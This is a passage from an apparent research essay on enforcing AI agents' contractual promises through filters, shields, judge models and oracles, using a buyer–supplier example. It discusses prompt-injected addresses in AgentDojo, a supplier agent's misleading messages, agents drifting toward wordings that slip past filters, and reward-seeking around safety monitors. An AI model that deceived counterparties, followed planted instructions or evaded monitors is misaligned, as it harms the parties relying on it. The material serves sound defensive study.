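AgentDojo has no written policies, so the company wrote a page of policy for each of its four task suites. It then measured the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when no attack was present. The filter lowered this rate by 5.0 points in the travel suite and 8.3 points in the banking suite, both drops small enough to be due to chance. It lowered the rate from 87.5% to 65.0% in the office suite and from 90.5% to 14.3% in the team-chat suite.

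Most of this loss comes from one predicate, which tests whether the user named the person, file or web address that the agent is about to act on. A bank customer usually names the recipient of a payment. In a team chat, a typical request is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team, and the agent learns the article's address only by reading the chat. An address planted by an attacker reaches the agent in the same way, so the rule treats the two addresses alike.

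A looser version of the team-chat rules let the agent complete 57.1% of its legitimate tasks, but 14.3% of the attacks then succeeded. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning the rule as written cannot remove this trade-off. They leave open whether another fact, such as whether a chat channel already appears in the firm's own records, would distinguish legitimate tasks from attacks. The problem is a missing rule if some recorded fact would do so, and missing information otherwise.

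A supplier's agent often acts on things it has read, such as a delivery address in an attachment or a substitute part in a catalogue. A buyer might welcome a rule that restricts the agent to addresses the buyer has typed in a message. The rule would mostly burden the supplier, which may refuse to install it.

### Fixed rules and a judge model on the same calls

A judge model, a language model that decides whether an action falls under a written agreement, could in principle read the whole sentence and avoid some of these mistakes. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such design, PolicyGuard, and ran it on the airline tasks. The agent completed about the same share of tasks with the judge (47.2%) as with the rules (47.6%). The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation by 74%, while a rule takes microseconds. With a smaller judge that the firm could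 run on its own machines, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, half the share with the rules.

The audit of 160 calls compares the verdicts more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the conversation and the encoded clauses, and it agreed with the reference set on only 51.6% of the calls. The sample deliberately included many violations, so this is not an overall accuracy rate. The 77 disagreements are more useful:

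- In 30 cases the records showed that the judge was wrong. It rejected some bookings as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window, for example, when they were 23 hours old.
- In 3 cases the reference set had missed a violation.
- In 43 cases the two sides read the clause about consent differently.
- The team could not resolve the remaining case.

The company that built the filter also settled these disagreements. A newer judge model would probably make fewer of the 30 factual errors, but it would not remove the 43 differences of interpretation. More than half of those are about whether one "yes" covers a whole list of announced changes or only one change. If it covers the whole list, the airline agent's violation rate without a filter falls by almost half. Anyone who writes a rule has to choose one of these readings, so the other party can object before signing. With a judge model, the parties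 may not find out which reading applies until they are in a dispute.

Much of the difficulty is in obtaining the facts, regardless of what evaluates them afterwards. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave the same structured facts about 20 tool-use scenarios to a set of logic rules, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. All three classified every scenario correctly. The test was small, and someone had already turned each scenario into facts such as "reads sensitive data" and "contacts the network".

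### Rules written by hand

Writing the rules by hand avoids the compiler's errors, but people can still make mistakes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks, called gates, for the same airline benchmark. With the gates, the share of tasks completed by an agent running on the small model GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was nearly the same when they repeated the test with new random seeds. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

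The team then audited the blocks, including those from a fifth gate it had tried but left out. A block counts as correct if the benchmark's own solution to the task also avoids the blocked change.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage change respects the allowance | 42 | 2 |
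| Basic economy (left out of the final four) | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

A clause can be entirely about recorded facts and still be easy to get wrong. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it concerns only cabin class, membership level and number of bags. The database holds these facts and a short rule can cover them, so someone apparently wrote the wrong rule. Baggage charges also account for all three airline violations that remained under NOMOS and for six of the judge model's errors.

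Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates in the retail setting, where NOMOS greatly reduced violations. The likely reason is that the shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, such as cancelling a shipped order. Most of the retail blocks in NOMOS concern missing consent, which a tool that receives only an order number cannot check. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can decide from the current database and the details of the proposed call, excluding those that need legal interpretation or human judgment.

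### What share of ordinary rules is structural?

In this section, a rule is structural if recorded facts, such as a status, an amount or the order of two events, determine whether it was followed. The largest count comes from software development. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected the rules that twelve open-source projects set for contributors and turned them into SWE-CC, a benchmark for coding agents. They wrote a checker for each of the 823 mandatory rules in scope.

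That result depends heavily on what they removed first. A language model extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation, and 770 of them fell out of scope on one of four grounds:

- The rule concerns something that the test run does not produce, such as a discussion with a reviewer.
- The documentation does not state what would count as passing.
- Another rule already covers the same check.
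- The rule applies only under some outside condition, such as the contributor being new to the project.

A further 166 rules were in scope but only gave advice, so they received no checker. Anyone programming the rules tried only those with a stated failure condition, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence about written rules in general.

Even among the 823, only 294 checkers determine exactly whether their rule was followed. One of these counts the characters in the first line of a commit message, the short note that accompanies a change to the code. The other 529 look for a visible sign that the rule was followed. For instance, the Django project requires these notes to be in the past tense, and its checker looks for a first verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. It agrees with a reader on 99.6% of 3,661 notes. Another project uses "astropy" for its software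 and "Astropy" for the organisation. Its checker accepts either spelling anywhere because it cannot determine which one a sentence refers to.

Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers and accepted about 87%, after weighting for the size of each project. Most of the faults they disagreed about involved checkers that applied a rule too widely. Some correct checkers lacked the evidence to reach a verdict. Checkers for code quality could decide only 27% of the cases where a rule applied, mostly because the recorded run did not contain the necessary test results. A checker averages 43 lines of code, so the SymPy project's 142 rules would take roughly 6,000 lines, far more than a buyer's engineer could read in an afternoon.

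About one in six of the extracted rules (294 of 1,759) has an exact check, and just under half have a check of some kind. These shares underestimate how much is structural, because the total includes duplicates and advice. Dang and colleagues do not publish a count for each ground of exclusion, so the shares cannot be corrected precisely. Among the 823 mandatory rules left after sorting, 36% have an exact check. The share is higher for flight-booking policies, where fixed predicates cover sixteen of the twenty in the PROBE study. The share seems to depend mostly on the subject. Rules about bookings refer to statuses and amounts that a database already stores, while rules about writing and design often refer to qualities that a person has to judge.

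The buyer and supplier can apply the first two tests from SWE-CC to a draft contract before anyone writes a rule. For each promise, they name the record that a checker would open, then define failure without words like "reasonably" or "appropriate". The price cap passes both tests. The promise not to mislead the buyer fails the second, and the stock promise fails the first until the filter receives a count from the buyer's warehouse.

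## Why do commitments about outcomes need a model of the world?

A filter can use a daily count from the buyer's warehouse to check whether the stock promise held today. The count alone is not enough to work out how much the supplier must ship today for the promise to hold on Thursday.

A promise about stock is harder to enforce than a promise about prices for three reasons. First, the effect comes after the action. A quote of 112 breaks the price cap at once, but if the supplier's agent skips a shipment on Monday, the stock isn't affected until the day the shipment should have arrived. Second, the trace does not include the stock, so part of the state is hidden. Third, other parties also affect the stock. The buyer's factory may run an extra shift, or a carrier may lose a pallet, whatever the supplier's agent does.

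A filter needs a model of the world to enforce a promise about outcomes. The model describes what can happen next, given the current state and the agent's action. It can be a table, a formula or a neural network, and the buyer has to trust it as much as the rule.

### How a shield looks ahead

Shields for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, plan ahead because an action's effects can appear later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A filter that blocks only the last metre of the drive is useless because the car can't stop by then, so the shield has to slow the car down long before anything goes wrong.

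To work out how early the shield must intervene, the method treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies one automaton for the rule and another for everything the environment might do after each action. An algorithm combines the two and finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the model. During a run, the shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of those states.

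One of their test cases closely resembles the stock promise. A 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow and fill the tank. The combined game has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second.

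Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent can break the rule only after the environment has done something the model excludes. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the algorithm counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, and from then on the shield as constructed allows every action. If the supplier's model has the factory taking at most 35 units a day and the factory takes 40 one Tuesday, the filter would stop restricting the agent unless someone had added a fallback.

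The records would at least show those 40 units, so an alarm could go off. A wrong reading of the state can be worse because it may go undetected. If the gauge on the water tank sticks at 50 litres, the readings may never contradict the model, and the shield will keep approving actions while the tank overflows. The guarantee depends on both the model and the measurement being correct. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

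### The stock promise in numbers

Suppose the buyer's warehouse holds 120 units this morning, and anything the supplier ships today arrives in time for use on day three. The factory's daily demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and each day is independent of the others. If the supplier ships q units today and D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the three days' demand, the stock at the end of day three is

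S = 120 + q − (D₁ + D₂ + D₃).

Total demand over three days has a mean of 60. The variances of independent days add up, so its standard deviation is √(3 × 5²), or about 8.7. Without a shipment, the stock therefore has a mean of 60, and the promised minimum of 50 is 10 units below that. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, the risk of a shortfall is

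risk(q) = Φ(−(10 + q) / 8.7).

For q = 0 this gives about 12%. Suppose the filter allows an estimated risk of at most 1%. Shipping 10 units leaves the risk slightly above that limit, and shipping 11 brings it down to 0.8%, so the filter requires a shipment of 11.

The buyer's engineer can check this rule in a few minutes, but the rule does not show whether the demand figures are right. The table gives the true risk in three worlds. In the last one, mean demand is 20 as expected, but a busy day is always followed by equally busy ones, so quiet days no longer offset busy ones within the three days.

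| Units shipped | Mean demand 20 | Mean demand 26 | Mean demand 20, same demand every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 82% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 36% | 8% |
| 29 | Below 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

If mean demand is really 26, the shipment of 11 units leaves a risk of about 36%, while the filter still calculates 0.8%. The rule is still short, but relying on it now requires trusting the demand estimate. The supplier gains from a low estimate, because it can then ship less and sell the parts elsewhere.

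An estimate like this is still fairly easy to audit, because it is a single number with a plain meaning and the buyer can compare it with what the factory used. If the model predicts 60 units in three days and the factory uses 78, that could be chance, which would produce such a result about 2% of the time. If it happens twice in a month, the estimate is probably wrong.

Current shielding software uses the same kind of risk limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that calculates, for every state and action, the probability of an eventual violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen limit. If no action is below the limit, it allows only the least risky ones. The user must still supply the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's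 states. The tool lists every state separately, which restricts it to small models.

A risk limit is weaker than the promise the supplier made. With a risk of 0.8% in each of a hundred separate three-day periods, the chance of at least one shortfall is about 54%. If demand follows a normal distribution, it has no upper limit, so no shipment can bring the risk to zero. If the parties agree that the factory never takes more than 35 units a day, three days use up at most 105, and a shipment of 35 units guarantees that the supplier keeps the promise. This shipment is more than three times the 11 units that satisfied the 1% limit.

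The limit of 35 also restricts how much the buyer may take. The tool can assume that other parties always choose the action that is worst for the agent. Under that assumption, no shipment is large enough if the buyer may take any number of parts. The buyer might even want a shortfall if the contract entitles it to compensation for one. The supplier would therefore be wise to promise only that stock will stay at 50 or more as long as the factory takes no more than 35 units a day. The filter then needs a record of what the factory takes.

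### Planning with an uncertain count

The calculation started from an exact count of 120. If the latest count is a few days old, the filter needs a state estimator, a component that infers hidden facts about the world from observations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses an estimator that involves no learning. It keeps a list of every state the world could be in, given the actions and observations so far. The shield allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards from every state on the updated list.

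Suppose someone counted 190 units two days ago and the factory uses between 5 and 35 a day, so between 120 and 180 units are left. The filter has to plan for 120, so it requires a shipment of 35. A fresh count of 160 would make the shipment unnecessary, because 55 units would remain even after three days of maximum demand. In one of the simulated tasks, the agent can similarly scan its surroundings instead of moving, which shortens the list of possible states.

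This guarantee doesn't require probabilities. The shield avoids bad states as long as the model includes every change that can really happen, and extra changes in the model only make the shield more cautious. Including every real change is still a strong requirement for a warehouse, because if the model leaves out theft or misplaced pallets, the true stock may not be on the list.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks over 5,000 episodes. On average, an agent without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes during learning and 1,023 after learning, while the shielded agent never broke it. An agent with the state estimator but no shield was still unsafe, because knowing where it might be did not stop it from choosing a dangerous action.

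They also switched the shield off after the agent had learned behind it for a while. When they removed it suddenly, the agent still broke the rule 502 times after learning. When they phased it out gradually, this fell to 5. These results give some support to a supplier who argues that its agent has learned to keep the promise and no longer needs the filter, but a buyer who wants a guarantee should still insist on it.

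### A learned detector with a fixed rule

Suppose the buyer lets the supplier mount a camera above the shelves, and a neural network counts the boxes. The rule stays the same, but one of its inputs now comes from an opaque component.

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) built a system in which a neural network finds the positions of the relevant objects in an image, and a small monitor uses these positions to determine whether an action is safe. The team checked the monitor's logic with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the monitor rejects an action, the system picks a random safe one instead.

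They prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The detector is never wrong about an object's position by more than a known distance ε.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and safe actions never lead it into a state where no safe action is left.
- The model of how the objects move includes everything that can happen.
- The model of how the agent itself can act is also correct.

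The monitor allows for the detector's error by keeping the agent a little further from every obstacle. The stock rule could include a similar margin. If the camera's count is never off by more than 4 units, requiring a count of at least 54 guarantees at least 50 units on the shelf.

In four simulated environments, the system took no unsafe actions during training, while the same learning algorithm without the monitor took between 3,733 and 13,983. In one environment, the agent could earn rewards by hitting an obstacle and then cleaning up the mess, much as a supplier might profit from a shortage by selling express handling. The monitor prevented this, although the agent would still have been rewarded for it.

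Hunt and colleagues consider their assumptions mild, which seems reasonable for their simple images, but the assumption about the detector is much harder to defend in a bargain. Nobody proved that the network's error stays below ε, and the experiments only show that it was accurate enough in those environments. A supplier also has more control over the scene than a simulated obstacle. It could deliver half-empty boxes, and a camera that counts boxes would report full stock. Hunt and colleagues suggest studying how well the detector withstands deliberate deception.

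With this design, the buyer can still test a specific number by sending someone to count the shelves on random days and comparing the results with the camera's. An error of 9 units would show that the assumed limit of 4 was wrong.

### When the model itself is learned

A handwritten model takes effort and may be wrong, so several teams have let the system learn its own. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build an automaton from the agent's experience and keep updating it during training. The shield blocks actions that led to trouble before and untried actions that the algorithm classes as similar. It allows other untried actions so that the agent can explore. The shield made undesired events much rarer but did not eliminate them, and the first breach of a new kind can always get through. For the buyer, an engineer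 can at least inspect an automaton more easily than a neural network.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the handwritten model with a neural network. Its "latent shielding" compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns how actions change it. Another learned component labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates possible futures and intervenes if too many contain a violation.

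According to the paper, this gives up the formal guarantee. Violations per test episode fell from 2.25 to 0.30 in a fixed grid world, and from 33.7 to 4.50 in grids that changed between episodes. A shield with access to the real simulator allowed no violations in either case, so the remaining ones come from the learned shield's imperfect model of the world and its limited sampling of possible futures. In a driving task with very unreliable controls, the learned shield did about as well as the simulator-based one.

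The agent also had to enter unsafe states during training to learn what they were like, and it did so more than a thousand times in the fixed grid. To train such a filter, a supplier would need records of many past stock shortages, and the buyer would not want to run short to provide them. He and colleagues point out that the shield has one advantage over methods without a model, because an engineer can reconstruct the simulated futures that caused it to intervene.

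More recent work applies the idea to robots with cameras. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explains that such filters depend on simulated futures in both training and use. These futures can be badly wrong when the training data contains nothing similar, for example when no recorded run entered the dangerous area. In *AnySafe* (2025), even the definition of failure is learned. A state counts as a failure if its latent representation is similar enough to that of a given example. Under such a filter, a promise about stock would roughly mean that the warehouse must not look too similar to an example image, and the filter would not contain the number 50.

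The formal results for classical filters do not automatically apply to filters that use learned models. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that these results assume known dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. An optimistic learned model can predict harmless results for unsafe actions, which makes the filter intervene too late. The paper proposes comparing each prediction with later sensor readings and planning for the worst state within the recent range of error. A stock filter could similarly add a margin after several days of unexpectedly high demand. Such corrections help only with errors that later observations reveal.

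*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a result about networks that learn to predict their own next latent state. Such a network can predict that state as well as possible while discarding every unstable part of the system, meaning the parts where small deviations grow. Its predictions would look excellent even though it had lost the information that matters most for safety.

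### What a camera cannot show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) measured how filters perform when an ordinary camera can't show a relevant fact. A robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax went above 72°C. One filter received only ordinary camera images, and another also received infrared images, which show temperature. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter had infrared images, but failed to lift it in 85% of them when the filter had only ordinary ones.

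Overall accuracy would have hidden part of the problem. A simple classifier using only the ordinary images judged 87% of moments correctly, mainly because most moments were safe. When the team gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, a buyer told that a stock estimator is 87% accurate still needs to know how often it is right when the stock is low.

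Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. In use, it received only ordinary images, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. This is consistent with the argument that no checker can distinguish two histories with the same trace, because the extra training added no information about the current temperature. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, and it was safer because it was more cautious, intervening earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared.

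In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it was not allowed to spill any. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. With camera images alone, the model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

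The team then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past errors, to limit missed spills to about 12%. With this threshold, both filters let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with the touch sensor, but by making it block most of the harmless movements too.

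The statistical guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. This is plausible for a robot that repeats the same task, but much less so for a supplier who learns where the threshold is and can choose which weeks to ship late.

Kim and colleagues also explain why a learned state differs from the demand estimate in the stock formula. When a designer names the hidden quantity, an estimator can at least include a measure of its uncertainty, but a learned representation may not represent the quantity at all. The buyer can check how uncertain the estimate of 20 units a day is, but couldn't get that information from a network that has never represented demand.

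### What both parties know and what a court can check

A more accurate estimate does not help if the other party can dispute it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore study a buyer and a seller who both learn the cost and value of their trade but cannot prove them to a court. Such facts are observable, because both parties can learn them, but not verifiable, because an outsider such as a court cannot establish them. A court can enforce only the terms that depend on verifiable facts. The parties must renegotiate everything else, which a buyer who has already adapted a production line wants to avoid.

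A filter is in a similar position to the court. Suppose the buyer's warehouse manager and the supplier's driver both look at the shelves on Friday and agree that about 45 units are left. They can both observe the shortage, but it doesn't affect the filter's verdict unless someone enters it in a record that the filter accepts.

A filter meant to prevent a shortage also has to act three days before the damage happens, on the evidence available then, whereas a court can wait until afterward, hear witnesses and compare conflicting documents. The filter therefore needs facts about the present and a forecast that both sides accept.

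Recording a number in the trace does not make it verifiable. The buyer may have no reason to believe the supplier's demand estimate, even if it appears in every log file. Likewise, the supplier may have no reason to believe the buyer's stock count if the buyer receives compensation for shortages. A better source would be an independent warehouse operator or a sensor that neither party can change without the other noticing.

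The type of model also affects how easily an expert can help settle a disagreement. If the parties disagree about the stock formula, an expert can recalculate it with a mean of 26 and show them the difference. With a latent safety filter, the expert can rerun the network and examine the simulated futures, but there may be no single assumption to correct.

### When a trusted source reports the outcome

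A promise about an outcome doesn't need a model of the world if a trusted source reports the outcome exactly, because a filter can then check the outcome as easily as an action. For example, a bank can report whether a payment has arrived. In a computer game, the program records the final score, so players can make contracts about scores without estimating anything.

Suppose an independent operator runs the warehouse and publishes a signed count at 18:00 every day. If the supplier's stock promise is about this count, the rule is as short as the price cap. The parties would still have to agree on whether faulty or returned parts count as stock. The promise would also no longer cover the hours between counts, so the stock could fall to 45 at noon and recover by evening without breaking it.

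An exact report removes the need for a model only when the parties want to settle afterwards. For example, the supplier could leave a deposit with a third party, and the filter could pay the buyer 500 for every evening with a count below 50. The filter needs no forecast, because it pays after the report. The supplier still has to predict demand to decide how much to ship, but it can use any neural network, since it pays for the errors. The buyer does not have to trust that network or even know it exists. But if a stopped production line costs the buyer 5,000 a day, a payment of 500 will not cover the loss, and the buyer will still want a filter that ships in time.

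## Why do commitments about meaning resist short rules?

The supplier also promised not to mislead the buyer about how much it can produce. To tell whether a reply breaks this promise, a filter needs some way to work out what the reply conveyed. Better counts and forecasts do not give it one, and it would still need one if it had the true production figure, the buyer's question and the agent's exact reply.

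### Three messages and three rules

Suppose the supplier can deliver at most 200 units a week, and the filter gets this figure from a source that both sides trust. The buyer is deciding whether to build a second production line, which would need 300 units a week. The supplier's agent wants the buyer to go ahead, and it could do any of the following:

- It writes "We can deliver 300 a week", which is false.
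- It writes "Other customers have had 300 a week from us". This is true, because two customers did before the supplier sold one of its machines.
- The buyer's agent writes "We are planning on 300 a week from you. What are your payment terms?" The supplier's agent replies "Thirty days" and doesn't mention volume.

In all three cases the buyer still expects 300. An engineer might try to prevent this with a keyword rule, which blocks every message that contains "can deliver", "can supply" or "capacity". A number rule would block every message that contains a number above 200. A field rule would block every message unless it includes a separate field, "units we can deliver per week", that matches the true figure. The table also includes two honest messages.

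| Message | Keyword rule | Number rule | Field rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can deliver 300 a week" | Blocks | Blocks | Sends it with "200" attached |
| "Other customers have had 300 a week from us" | Misses | Blocks | Sends it with "200" attached |
| "Thirty days", with the 300 uncorrected | Misses | Misses | Sends it with "200" attached |
| "We can deliver 200 a week" | Blocks wrongly | Allows | Sends it with "200" attached |
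| "We can't deliver 300 a week, only 200" | Allows | Blocks wrongly | Sends it with "200" attached |

The number rule blocks more of the dishonest messages, but only because the misleading sentence happens to contain the number 300. It also blocks the correction that the buyer needs most.

The field rule doesn't judge the text. It helps the buyer, who gets the true figure every time, even when the agent doesn't mention volume. In effect, the supplier has replaced a promise not to mislead with a promise to state its capacity. But if the agent adds "The form only shows our standard allocation, and others have had far more", the buyer may well believe that sentence over the number.

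### Many wordings for one claim

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a finite automaton can enforce any list of banned phrases without error, using one step per character. A keyword rule can also take a little context into account, for example by blocking "300" unless "can't deliver" comes right before it.

The promise, however, is about a claim, which the agent can make in many ways. "Your new line won't be a problem for us" contains no listed phrase and no number. "We can do 60 every working day" comes to 300 over a five-day week, but 60 is below the limit. A sentence with six places where the writer can choose among five expressions has 15,625 versions (5⁶).

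The engineer can keep adding banned phrases, but the agent chooses its words after each version of the list is fixed. An agent that learns from closed deals might also drift towards wordings that get past the filter, without anyone intending it. A learned classifier handles paraphrase much better than a list does, but nobody can predict its errors by reading it.

### The same words in different conversations

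The message "Other customers have had 300 a week from us" misleads a buyer who has just asked what to expect, but it is an honest answer to "What is the most you have ever delivered to one customer in a week?" A checker that receives only the message gets the same input in both conversations, so it must be wrong in one of them.

A rule applied to the whole conversation would have the missing information, but it would have to match the reply to the right question, which may be twenty messages back, and account for what the buyer has learned since. For example, if the agent explained on Monday that it can now deliver only 200, the sentence about other customers would not mislead the buyer on Wednesday.

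Silence is harder to handle because a filter acts on proposed actions, and saying nothing isn't one. The filter can only catch the silence by treating the next message, "Thirty days", as a reply that should have contained a correction. A rule requiring the agent to correct every wrong figure the buyer mentions would also make it speak up when the buyer overestimates the supplier's production costs, a duty few negotiators would accept. Someone has to decide which mistakes the supplier must correct, because the production figure alone doesn't determine that.

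The buyer's agent wrote down that it was planning on 300. If it had made the same assumption without writing it down, the trace would contain no sign of the misunderstanding.

### Words with unsettled edges

Even a careful reader who has the whole conversation sometimes can't tell whether a term applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". Better drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but not eliminate them.

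He gave two reasons. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's toy car, so someone has to decide when a toy car turns up.

"Capacity" has doubtful cases too. The plant might make 200 units on normal shifts and 260 with overtime, and the supplier could deliver 300 by buying 40 from a competitor. The parties can agree to count only units from scheduled shifts. They may then discover that they never discussed whether to count the 50 units that one customer reserves every week and usually cancels. "Mislead" has even more doubtful cases, such as an optimistic forecast that the agent labels as a forecast.

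In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow examined when it is worth settling such questions in advance. In his terms, lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", a court supplies much of the content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and to follow, because people have to predict what a court will decide. A rule is therefore usually better when the same situation comes up often.

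The price cap is a rule in this sense, and a supplier that sends thousands of quotes will easily recover the cost of writing it. The promise not to mislead is a standard. A filter needs a verdict before the message goes out, so it can't wait for a court. It must either apply a rule that someone has already written or guess how a judge would later apply the standard. A classifier that the parties freeze before signing fixes every verdict in advance, like a rule, but neither party can read those verdicts.

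Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, describes a famous dispute over the ordinary word "chicken" in a contract for 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken. The buyer thought the word meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying, while the seller thought it meant any chicken, young or old. The court consulted dictionaries, the negotiations (partly in German), trade usage, government inspection standards and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. The buyer lost because it had the burden of proof. The contract could have specified birds "suitable for broiling", but Grimmelmann notes that the parties could then have argued about the temperature and the cooking time.

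His main argument is that writing a contract as a program hides ambiguity instead of removing it. A program has a definite meaning only because its users agree on how to run it. For instance, 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7.15 but 1.5 in Python 3.7.1.

This could affect even the price cap. Suppose the supplier quotes a total of 40,399 for 400 units, and the filter divides to get the unit price. The newer version gives 100.9975, which is over the cap. The older one drops the fraction and gives 100, so the quote goes through.

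One of Grimmelmann's examples is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum ledger. In 2016, someone used a flaw in the code to take about $60 million. Most Ethereum users then changed the ledger's software to effectively undo the transfers. A minority refused and continued with the original record, so the contract now has two histories.

The argument is correct, but a price cap is still easier to specify than a promise not to mislead. The parties can name a Python version in the contract and test the division in a minute. No comparable step would settle what "mislead" means, because the disagreement is about which conduct they want to prohibit.

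### Oracles and the suit dispute

A program cannot observe the world directly, so a smart contract relies on an oracle, an outside source that reports what happened. The warehouse operator who publishes a daily stock count would be one. According to Grimmelmann, the oracle can be a trusted person, an automatic data feed or a group of people whose agreed answer the software accepts. Feeds work well for questions such as the price of a cryptocurrency, but Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that feeds can't settle questions that require someone to interpret the evidence.

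An oracle that answers such a question also determines what the contract's words mean. If it reports that the seller delivered "chicken", the birds count as chicken under that contract.

This happened on a large scale in 2025 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay out if a stated event occurs. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rules, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, required a genuine photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. "A consensus of credible reporting" would settle the question, but the rules did not define "suit".

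On 24 June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO event in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says the jacket and trousers were apparently cut from the same fabric but were less traditional in shape than a classic suit. Critics objected that he wore no tie, and some said the jacket and trousers did not match. The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, but that the oracle had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not one.

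The reference to credible reporting might have avoided the argument about tailoring, but it led to another one. A participant quoted by DL News argued that, under the rules, all that mattered was whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, and that the media plainly did, while opponents argued about the jacket itself.

The oracle was UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token decide disputed questions by vote. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days. After a challenge, token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. Voters who back the losing answer forfeit part of their deposit.

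*Market Resolution and Response*, a page in the community-written Polymarket Guide, reports three votes on the suit. In each of the first two, about 93% of the voting power supported "no suit yet". In the third, 93.25% supported "no" and 5.44% supported "yes", and the market settled as "no" on 8 July. The guide gives the trading volume as $242 million, as do Accrue and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Another tracker, Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July*, gives $275 million. Volume counts a share every time it is traded, so less money than either figure depended on the final answer.

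Some traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote, which UMA's co-founder denied. The Defiant reports that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens cast in an average vote. If turnout was close to average, "no" would have won even without them. The more general worry is that buying control of the oracle could in principle cost less than a large market is worth, because all UMA tokens combined were worth only $95 million.

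Nobody in this dispute claimed that the program had malfunctioned, and photographs of the clothes were public. With a filter for the promise not to mislead, every relevant fact could likewise be on record while the parties still disagree about what counts as misleading. Liu and colleagues observe that a final vote makes the winning answer correct by definition, which leaves no separate standard for checking it. They propose a second level of review after the market has settled. Reviewers would identify incorrect votes, penalise the voters and use the penalties to compensate the traders who lost out, but the parties would then have to trust the reviewers.

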